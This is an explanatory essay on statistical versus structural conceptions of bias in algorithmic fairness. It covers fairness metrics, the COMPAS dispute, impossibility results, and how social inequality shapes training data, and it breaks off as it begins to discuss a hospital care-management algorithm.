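# Statistical and structural readings of bias in algorithmic fairness

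## What bias and social structure mean in this debate

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research on whether decisions that rely on computer predictions treat social groups justly. Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use such predictions to rank applicants, approve loans, decide who waits for trial in jail and allocate care. The field draws on computer science, statistics, law and philosophy. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces similar work to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to judge the fairness of educational tests by how well the tests predicted performance at school or work. Much of the current research concerns "bias", a word that people in the field use for rather different things.

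Suppose an engineering firm uses a program to choose candidates for interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the program picks 200 of the men and 120 of the women. On the statistical reading, bias is a measurable deviation or disparity in data, estimates or predictions. A statistical analyst starts from the gap between 20% and 12%, then checks whether the predictions are less accurate for women and whether the firm's records cover enough women to support an estimate. On the structural reading, bias is a product of social institutions, practices and power relations that data and algorithms carry forward. A structural analyst asks why the women's records differ from the men's, which might depend on who is free to work late or how managers assign the projects that lead to good reviews. The two analysts could accept each other's numbers and still disagree about where the bias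 lies and what would remove it.

### How a model learns from past records

The firm's program is a predictive model. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe the usual procedure. Developers collect data on past cases, run a learning algorithm on it to produce a model that predicts some outcome as well as possible, and use the model to guide action. For the engineering firm, each past case is an employee it hired a few years ago, recorded as a row in a table. Most columns hold inputs, such as degree, years of experience and gaps in employment. One column holds the outcome variable, the recorded quantity that developers train the model to predict. Here it might be the rating out of 100 that a manager gave the employee after the first year.

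The learning algorithm searches for the input weights that bring the predicted ratings closest to the recorded ones. A new applicant has no recorded rating, so the model predicts one from the applicant's inputs, and the firm interviews everyone above a cut-off. "Algorithm" could refer to either the learning procedure or the model it produces. Fazelpour and Danks note that discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model.

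Someone has to choose the outcome variable, because databases don't directly record whether a person is a good employee. Fazelpour and Danks use the example of a university that wants to predict "student success", which it could measure by grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students. The choice of year can also matter. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, admissions decisions based on predicted first-year grades will treat them worse than decisions based on predicted second-year grades.

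A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Deleting the column for a protected attribute from a dataset does not remove the information, since other columns can serve as proxies for it. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, give the example of ZIP codes, which correlate highly with race.

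### Bias as deviation from a standard

Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, in its most neutral sense, as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some norm or standard. Occasional random errors don't count as bias under this definition. Because the definition leaves the standard open, anyone judging whether a system is biased must first specify the standard it should match.

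Fazelpour and Danks cite the philosopher Louise Antony for this idea, though her own account is a little different. *The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony 2022) defends a neutral sense of the word, in which a bias is a bent or tendency, and people could not come to know the world without some. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) calls this the functional view, on which a bias is whatever steers a reasoner toward one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, assumes that light comes from above and uses that assumption to recover depth from the flat image on the retina. Johnson contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defines bias as a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm, and therefore always a fault. Fazelpour and Danks also define bias as departure from a standard, but their definition is neutral, like Antony's, because the standard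 need not be a good one.

The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with two professions in the United States: women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from the share of women in the population, so both are statistical biases by that standard. Whether either is a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and how the present one came about. Danks and London add that a deviation that disadvantages women may be better evidence of discrimination, given the history of workplace discrimination against them.

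The engineering firm's model can get three different verdicts in the same way. Suppose that gaps in employment go with low ratings among men but not among women, who more often took the gaps to look after children. A model with a column for sex can pick up this difference and predict accurately for both groups, so it passes a statistical standard. But a decision rule that explicitly considers sex risks what US lawyers call disparate treatment, and the accurate model may fail a legal standard. If the firm deletes the column, the model has to treat all gaps alike, and it will now underrate women who have them. Danks and London describe this kind of situation as a forced choice between legal and statistical bias. (Deleting the column does not settle the legal question either. A practice can also be unlawful for its disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group without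 a business justification.)

Both versions of the model might fail a moral standard. If managers keep the best projects for men, women's ratings will be lower, and a model that predicts those ratings accurately will pass the disadvantage on to the next applicants. Danks and London consider the opposite policy for a program that allocates health care. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that show a desired distribution instead of the actual one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

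The standard also depends on the task. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had none at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Stinson had also supervised a university exam where alphabetical sorting put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, nearly all of them Asian. That hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so the sorting did no harm. The Toronto case is hard to explain if bias is a flaw in data, because the list of surnames was accurate.

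### The estimator definition

Statisticians use "bias" in a narrower sense. An estimator is a rule for calculating a guess at an unknown quantity from a sample. Its bias, in the definition that Edenberg and Wood report, is the difference between the estimator's expected value and the true value, where "expected" means the average over all the samples that one might have drawn. Say the firm wants to know the average first-year rating that the women in its applicant pool would earn:

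True average: 70. Average of the estimates over many samples: 64.
Bias = expected estimate − true value = 64 − 70 = −6.

One sample might give an estimate of 59 and another 71. Bias is the error that remains after this scatter averages out, and a larger sample does not remove it if, for example, the firm keeps drawing its sample from a department where ratings run low. In the strict sense, only an estimator can be biased, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that "biased data" is a loose term for data that lead to biased estimates. Statisticians do not always want to remove the bias. Danks and London mention estimators that are deliberately biased because they vary less from one small sample to the next, which makes them more reliable in use.

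Whether an estimator is statistically biased depends on what counts as the true value. Suppose the women's work deserves 70 but their managers rate it 64. An estimator that averages 64 is then unbiased for the ratings but six points too low for the quality of the work. More generally, Edenberg and Wood point out that statistical bias is limited as a definition of fairness because it does not account for biases in the underlying data.

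This is compatible with the statistical reading, since measurement error is a statistical problem too. Mitchell and colleagues class it with unrepresentative sampling as statistical bias, and use "societal bias" for what would remain if sampling and measurement were both perfect. They argue that a perfect record of who committed crimes would be free of statistical bias but still biased in the normative sense, because crime rates themselves reflect objectionable social arrangements, including the way the law defines crime. The same could be true of the engineering firm. If women's work really does average 64 because they had the worse projects, then every entry in the table is correct and no estimator has to deviate from the true value. Someone who still wants to call this bias has to say what is wrong with the arrangements that produced the work.

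### Social structure and structural injustice

A social structure is the lasting pattern of institutions, rules, resources and positions that shapes what people can do. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the most influential account of how such a pattern can be unjust. The idea is older, but the survey article *Structural injustice* credits her with making the term popular in the 2000s.

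In a lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) built her account of structural injustice on a story about housing. Sandy, a single mother of two, works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to leave her apartment when a developer buys the run-down building to convert it into condominiums. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help, but the few apartments near the mall are expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy spends her savings on the down payment for a car and settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from work. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she can no longer pay, and she and her children may become homeless.

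Nobody in the story breaks a rule or means Sandy harm. Young also denies that Sandy's situation is bad luck, because a shortage of decent, affordable housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing to the market. The shortage comes from the ordinary actions of renters, home buyers, lenders, developers, planners and many others. Young says in the lecture that "social structures exist only in the action and interaction of persons", though past actions leave behind things like highways and rail lines that limit what people can do later.

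Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, says structural injustice exists when the combined operation of actions in institutions puts large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or deprives them of the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while it enables others to dominate or gives them abundant resources. Young distinguishes it from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberately repressive policy. The Toronto case also differs from structural injustice, because although slow hiring caused the delay, one identifiable decision, to sort by surname, determined which pupils had to wait. A random order would not have singled out the pupils at the end of the alphabet. Nobody can trace Sandy's trouble to a single decision, and Young went on to develop a separate theory of responsibility for such cases.

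The argument is weakest in its step from "socially caused" to "unjust". Young admits that some people will contest this step, then assumes for the rest of the lecture that Sandy's condition is an injustice. The story alone will not persuade a reader who thinks that a series of fair transactions can only have a fair result. But it does show how such a process can produce an accurate record. If a lender's model received Sandy's file, the file would list a recent forced move, a car loan and no savings, and all three entries would be true.

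Some writers conclude that "bias" is the wrong word for harms of this kind. Kinjal Dave, in an essay for the research institute Data & Society, traces the term back through social psychology to Walter Lippmann's 1922 account of stereotypes, which was a theory of individual perception. Dave argues that calling an algorithm biased treats it as a flawed individual, although algorithms work at the level of institutions such as schools, businesses and governments. This seems right about the word's history but less right about some of its present uses. Johnson imagines an admissions officer who looks only at standardized test scores and never learns an applicant's gender. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks the functional view can still count the officer's method as gender-biased, whatever the officer thinks.

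### Three uses of "structural"

In Young's work, and in the structural reading, "structural" refers to social institutions and the positions people occupy in them. Technical papers often use the word differently. Ferrara's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), studies networks and rankings, and applies "structural" to any setting where relationships among entities do much to shape outcomes. In one of its examples, a navigation system that always recommends the shortest path sends all the passing customers down a few streets, and businesses on nearby streets lose their chance to be seen. Networks like this often reflect social divisions, so the subject overlaps with Young's, but an analyst can measure and correct the traffic without any account of the institutions behind the street plan. The thesis also uses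 "statistical" in a special sense, to mean replacing single-number fairness scores with hypothesis tests that take sample size into account.

In causal modelling, "structural" describes equations. A structural equation writes a variable as a function of its direct causes and a term for everything left out, for example

rating = f(experience, project quality, other factors).

The equation is structural because it should keep holding when someone intervenes on a cause, say by giving an employee a better project. Ferrara's literature review includes counterfactual fairness, a fairness definition built on causal models, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. A causal model can represent the effects of institutions, but it can also contain an arrow from sex to rating without representing any institution.

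### Two readings, often combined

The statistical and structural readings are ideal types, deliberately simplified to make the difference clear. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 AI papers that mention bias. Across the resulting 18 topics, they found two broad conceptions of bias, a technical one concerned with how well a system performs and a sociotechnical one concerned with its social and ethical consequences. These results don't measure fairness researchers' views, because the sample includes papers on the adjustable "bias" parameters inside neural networks and on the "bias field" that distorts MRI scans, neither of which has anything to do with social groups.

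Many authors use both readings at once, as Mitchell and colleagues do when they divide biased data into statistical and societal parts. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tries to quantify a similar division for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. In its regression model, 79.42% of the bias in the output comes from the dataset, which the paper attributes to historical and structural inequality, and 20.58% comes from the model itself. These figures come from a single regression, so the decimals should not be taken too seriously. The paper argues that the split matters in law because, where a model amplifies a social bias instead of copying it, a fairness constraint should not run into the objections that US law raises against affirmative action.

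Statistical and structural bias also call for different remedies. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, follows a 2016 AI Now Institute report in separating errors in data collection from data that record structural discrimination. Developers can often deal with collection errors by cleaning the data or improving the method. The article warns that when the data record structural discrimination, the remedy may also be structural and much harder to agree on politically.

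## How bias is measured as a statistical property

An auditor of the engineering firm's program could start from the fact that it picked 20% of the men and 12% of the women for interview. The rest of a statistical audit is mostly choosing what to compare and how large a difference to tolerate. The arithmetic is usually simple, and most of the disagreement in the field is about these choices.

### From a gap to a correction

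The auditor first chooses the groups to compare, usually by a protected attribute. Here they are men and women, though an auditor could combine sex with race to form subgroups. The auditor then chooses a measure, the simplest being the selection rate. The rates here are 12% and 20%, which is a gap of 8 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.6.

The auditor then needs a threshold, since two groups will almost never have exactly the same rate. In US hiring, the usual threshold is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission introduced in 1978. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe it as a rule of thumb that an employer may be liable for disparate impact if one group's hiring rate is below four-fifths of another's. They add that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard limit. The firm's ratio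 is 0.6, so to reach 0.8 the program would have to pick 160 women instead of 120.

A fixed threshold does not depend on the number of people counted. If one of ten women got an interview, compared with 20% of men, the ratio would be 0.5, which looks worse than 0.6, but one more interview would close the gap. A job site with millions of users could pick 20% of men and 16.5% of women and pass the rule, although chance is very unlikely to explain a difference on that scale. Ferrara therefore replaces the threshold with a hypothesis test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. The method also gives the smallest disparity that an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. If the disparity is smaller than that, the data cannot show whether it is due to chance.

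If the gap is real, the developers try to correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe how researchers begin with an ideal of fairness, express it as a metric, and then modify the system until the metric improves. The same ideal can be expressed as different metrics. Someone who thinks sex should be irrelevant to hiring could require that predictions be statistically independent of sex, or that sex have almost no causal effect on them, and a program can meet one requirement but not the other.

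The firm could adjust the data, for instance by giving more weight to the records of highly rated women. It could instead train the model with a penalty that grows with the gap, so that the learning algorithm gives up some accuracy for parity. Or it could keep the model and lower the cut-off for women. Ferrara compares these methods. Changing the data works with any learning algorithm but may destroy patterns that are real and useful. A training penalty usually gives the best balance of accuracy and parity, but it only suits particular kinds of model. A new cut-off can make the output worse, but it needs no retraining, which helps when a system is already in use. A separate cut-off for women would also bring back the legal problem of disparate treatment.

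### Errors in samples and in recorded outcomes

Sometimes the gap, or the lack of one, arises because the data came from an unrepresentative sample. For example, a lender might receive applications from 100 people in some group, 60 of whom would repay. If it approves 40 and 36 of them repay, its records will show a repayment rate of 90%, when the rate for all the applicants would have been 60%. A model trained on those records will learn only about the kind of person the lender already trusts. The missing outcomes also limit what an auditor can find out. As *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out, some fairness measures require the true outcome for everyone, including the people the system turned down. The lender in this example cannot count the 24 rejected applicants who would have repaid.

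A model trained on a small sample can also learn a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The model may learn that the name predicts default and give the next applicant named Jamila a lower score. If the pattern is a coincidence, more data will probably remove it.

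More data will not remove bias when the outcome variable is wrong. Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they offend no more often. An auditor who checks the predictions against the same arrest records will find them accurate. Edenberg and Wood raise this worry about COMPAS, since Black men in the United States are more likely to live where the police presence is greater. A hospital algorithm that used medical cost as a proxy for medical need had a similar fault.

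### Three measures of fairness

Most audits use some version of three measures. In the formulas below, A is a person's group and Y is the recorded outcome, 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. Ŷ is the model's yes-or-no prediction, and S is the model's score, if it produces one. P(B | C) is the probability of B among people for whom C is true.

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

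P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Error-rate parity means equal false positive rates (the first line), equal false negative rates (the second), or both. Many papers call the combination "equalized odds":

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For every score s:

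P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Demographic parity is the easiest measure to check because it requires no outcome data. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that most disparate-impact statutes use a ratio of selection rates, which is nearly the same measure. The usual objection is that demographic parity ignores base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan, a lender who predicted repayment perfectly and lent to exactly those who would repay would violate it.

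Defenders of demographic parity can reply that the base rates are themselves the problem. In examining this reply, Hertweck and colleagues separate measurement bias, where a CV misrepresents what a candidate can do, from what they call life's bias, where people born with the same potential develop different abilities because of, for example, their schools. They give two counterexamples to the rule that demographic parity is right exactly when group differences come from mismeasurement or from unjust disparities. So even a full account of where a difference came from may not show whether to enforce parity.

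The false positive rate is the number of people the model wrongly flags divided by the number of people who do not have the outcome. An easy mistake is to divide by everyone flagged, which gives a different quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry contains this mistake in its definition. The COMPAS dispute was largely about which of these two denominators matters.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and any score above 4 on the ten-point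 scale as a prediction of it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of flagged defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

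The replies to ProPublica used the other denominator. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row of the table, which showed that a flagged Black defendant was about as likely to be rearrested as a flagged white defendant. Flores and colleagues, a group of academic critics, checked calibration and found that each score went with roughly the same rate of new arrests in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and confirmed both sides' figures. The gap in error rates remained when the cut-off was raised to 7 from ProPublica's 4, which some critics had called too low.

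ProPublica's dataset also contained too many recidivists, because the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected this, and the overall recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates and the last row of the table are therefore too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the error rates hardly change. Each error rate uses only people with a new arrest or only people without one, so extra members of one group do not affect the rate in the other.

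Whether a score counts as calibrated also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years. A high score therefore indicated a lower risk of rearrest for women than for men, although it indicated about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

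### Why the measures conflict

Both sides of the dispute were right about their numbers, and a short derivation shows why. Take any group and let p be its base rate. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, so correctly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. For each correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate, FPR:

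FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this equation with the COMPAS reanalysis. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ.

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate of new arrests is 50%, and the model correctly flags 350 of the 500 people who will have one. With a PPV of 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 150 people, or 30% of the 500 with no new arrest. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The model correctly flags 210 of 300 people and wrongly flags 90, or about 12.9% of the 700 with no new arrest. The model is equally reliable for both groups in the sense that Northpointe cared about, but its false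 positive rate is more than twice as high for the first group.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates contributed to the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If white defendants had the same base rate as Black defendants but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would rise from 23% to about 38%. When the gap is divided this way, the difference in base rates accounts for most but not all of it.

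Strictly, the equation concerns PPV, which depends on a cut-off, and a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs at a particular cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the conflict for the scores themselves. Suppose that scores are probabilities and that they are accurate in each group, so that 10% of the people with a score of 0.1 have the outcome, and so on. Then the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people with the outcome and y the average score of the people without it. Error-rate parity for scores requires x and y to be the same in both groups. In each group,

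p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

With a base rate of 50%, y must equal 1 − x, and with a base rate of 30%, it must equal three-sevenths of 1 − x. Both can be true only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. So the conditions are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate compatibility requires something close to one of these cases. The proof doesn't depend on using a computer, so a judge who estimated risks by intuition would face the same conflict.

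*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of the three measures, including demographic parity, conflict when base rates differ. It extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of criteria.

These theorems are about exact or nearly exact equality, and real systems miss it by varying amounts. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how the amounts relate. For a score that is calibrated over the population as a whole,

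imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (q₁ − q₀)

where imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between people of different groups with the same outcome, and miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcome between people with the same score. On the right, q₁ is one group's share of the people with the outcome, and q₀ is its share of the people without it. In ProPublica's data, Black defendants made up about 66% of the Black and white defendants with a new arrest and 55% of those without, a difference of roughly 0.12. A score with a mean squared error of 0.20 would have a total of about 0.023 to divide between the two kinds of unfairness, and improving the error to 0.15 would reduce the total to about 0.017. A correction that leaves accuracy alone only moves unfairness from one side to the other. One caution is that the terms have signs. Unfairness in one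 direction can cancel unfairness in the other, so a small total does not guarantee that each part is small.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning to avoid the conflict between calibration and equalized odds. Spanning is weaker than calibration and follows from it, keeps some of its useful properties, and is consistent with equalized odds in ordinary cases. Whether Spanning preserves what people wanted from calibration is not a mathematical question.

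### What measurement makes possible

The COMPAS dispute is also good evidence for the statistical reading. ProPublica could test Northpointe's model even though it was secret, because the measures use only predictions and outcomes. Critics could try a different cut-off or measure on the same data and say exactly where they disagreed. One critic found an error in the data and could tell which results it affected. This made the dispute easier to check than most arguments about injustice. The same measures work on any system that produces predictions, so a county could compare COMPAS with a rival score or with its own judges.

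A plaintiff who claims disparate impact in a United States court can start from selection rates, without proving intent. Edenberg and Wood report that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks disparate impact became the prevailing definition of unintentional algorithmic discrimination partly because people can measure it with existing data from a single setting. Narayanan means this partly as a criticism, since other injustices "seem illegible to regulators". But intent is hard to prove even when a human makes the decision, and a rule that regulators can apply is valuable to the people it protects.

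Measurable faults can also lead a company to act. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental résumé screener. Its developers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". They removed that effect but could not be sure that the program would not sort by sex in other ways. Supporters of auditing often cite this case, but it is mixed evidence for the statistical reading, because Amazon detected a bias that came from an unrepresentative sample but remedied it by dropping the tool.

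### Which measures bear on fairness

If the measures conflict, fair prediction may usually be impossible, or some of the measures may have little to do with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends the second view with a thought experiment. Each person in a population is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm reports the labeled chance as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden takes it as obvious that this algorithm is perfectly fair, and no other could predict better.

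Now suppose room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 3/10 in room A and 4/10 in room B, and the false negative rate is 1/10 in room A and 4/10 in room B. Demographic parity also fails, because the algorithm predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, only calibration holds. A single fair case that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require it, and Hedden concludes that calibration is the only one of the eleven that might be necessary.

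The error rates differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has mostly close ones. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had already shown that, with real predictions, two groups can face the same standard and still have different error rates if more people in one group are close to the cut-off. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a talk announcement, Goel argues that requiring equal error rates or forbidding the use of protected attributes can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect. Broward County illustrates the second danger, since using one scale for both sexes overstated women's risk there.

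The two groups in the worked example above illustrate the first. A court could equalize their false positive rates by making the score less accurate for the second group, until it wrongly flagged 210 people instead of 90. Both rates would then be 30%, but nobody in the first group would be better off. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and gives a similar case.

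Corbett-Davies and Goel value calibration less than Hedden does. They consider it desirable but a poor guarantee of fair decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, by Fleisher, includes an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores loan applicants by ZIP code alone. Within each ZIP code, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the score is calibrated. But the bank chose this method to discriminate against Black applicants, who mostly live in the poorer ZIP codes.

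Fleisher also describes a case where a fair system violates calibration. A city must decide which houses need lead paint removed. Missing a house could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk for them than for other homeowners. It seems right that nobody has a reasonable complaint about the city's decision, though Hedden could answer that a system that gives every house the same score is hardly making predictions.

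*People are not coins* (2022), by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, gives the most direct reply to the coin case. A coin's label gives the objective chance for that coin, whereas COMPAS estimates one person's risk from other people's records, and Viganò and colleagues think fairness measures are meant for predictions of the second kind. Fleisher answers by changing the example so that the coins come from factory runs and each label records how earlier coins from the same run landed. The rooms still have different error rates, and the procedure still looks fair. This answers the objection as stated, but it leaves a difference that Hedden concedes. Room membership has no history of oppression behind it and no influence on how anyone's coin lands.

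Calibration is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lily Hu (2025) objects that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS, for example, is calibrated by race but not by sex.

Other philosophers think the answer depends on how the prediction is used. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that unequal calibration is unfair in some contexts and harmless in others. Fleisher reports an example from Clinton Castro that makes the same point about false positives. If a high risk score earns a defendant free anger-management counselling instead of jail time, few people would object that men get too many false positives. Hedden replies to such arguments that the decision is then unfair, not the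 prediction. This usage is coherent, but people in the COMPAS dispute were mainly worried about who would be in jail.

Hedden's argument seems to succeed against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But ProPublica's complaint depends only on the weaker claim that the gap in Broward County was a sign of something unfair, and Hedden explicitly allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Fleisher builds a general account on this idea, in which each measure provides evidence whose weight depends on the task and on what people know about the background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) likewise treat an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that an institution cares less about one group.

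On the evidence view, an auditor needs to know why the rates differ before deciding what the difference means. According to the same entry, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. They think the unfairness is especially serious when earlier injustice caused the lower accuracy. An auditor can measure the difference in accuracy from predictions and outcomes, but needs evidence about how the group came to be disadvantaged to find out whether injustice caused it.

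## How social structure reaches data and predictions

Social structure can affect a model in several ways. Unequal conditions can change what people actually do, and an accurate model will then reproduce the inequality. Institutions also decide what to record about people, and their records can misrepresent some groups more than others. Once a model is in use, the decisions it guides can change the data that developers train it on next. A single system may have all three problems, but each calls for different evidence and a different repair.

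### Accurate predictions of unequal outcomes

Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Applicants with secure incomes repay 90% of the time, and the others 60%. In group A, 80% of applicants have secure incomes, compared with 40% in group B. The lender's model gives each applicant the correct probability of repayment, either 0.9 or 0.6, and the lender approves anyone at 0.75 or above.

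| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with secure incomes (all approved) | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants who would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 720 | 360 |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 120 | 360 |
| Share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses | 14% | 50% |

Unequal access to permanent jobs affects a lending model's predictions even when the model isn't given applicants' group membership. Employers decide who gets a permanent job. People without one are more likely to miss a payment because their hours or wages can fall at short notice. Lenders record the missed payments accurately, and the algorithm correctly learns from them that insecure income predicts default.

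The scores are calibrated, since a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repayment in both groups, but the parity measures show a gap. The lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses 14% of group A and 50% of group B. Among people who would default, it approves 50% of group A (80 of 160) and 14% of group B (40 of 280).

None of these figures depends on why incomes differ. Group B might consist mostly of people in their twenties, most of whom will have secure incomes in ten years. Or employers might be refusing to give members of group B permanent jobs. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the table is the same in both. No combination of demographic parity, error-rate parity and calibration could distinguish them, because these criteria use only the group, the score, the decision and the outcome.

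Other statistical methods, such as causal modelling, can go further. A comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a similar case. Some employers are less likely to hire people with disabilities, which makes it harder for those people to repay a loan. Kusner and Loftus suggest that a causal model could estimate what repayment would have been without the discrimination. They point out that many causal models can fit the same data, so the modeller needs experiments or expert knowledge to choose among them. In the lending example, someone would have to find out how local employers hire.

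The lender can equalise approvals without such knowledge. To approve 80% of group B, it could keep the 400 applicants with secure incomes and add 400 of the other 600. Of those 400, 240 would repay and 160 would default. The 240 would benefit, but the 160 may find it harder to borrow again. The share of group B with secure incomes would still be 40%, so unless the loans themselves lead to better jobs, the lender will have to make the same correction next year.

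### What institutions choose to record

Every record in the lending example was true and relevant. A record can also be true but measure the wrong thing, as when a US health algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need.

American hospitals run care-management programs that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms. Outside researchers can usually see only what such a product does, but this team also had the algorithm's inputs, the outcome it predicted and data on the patients' later health.

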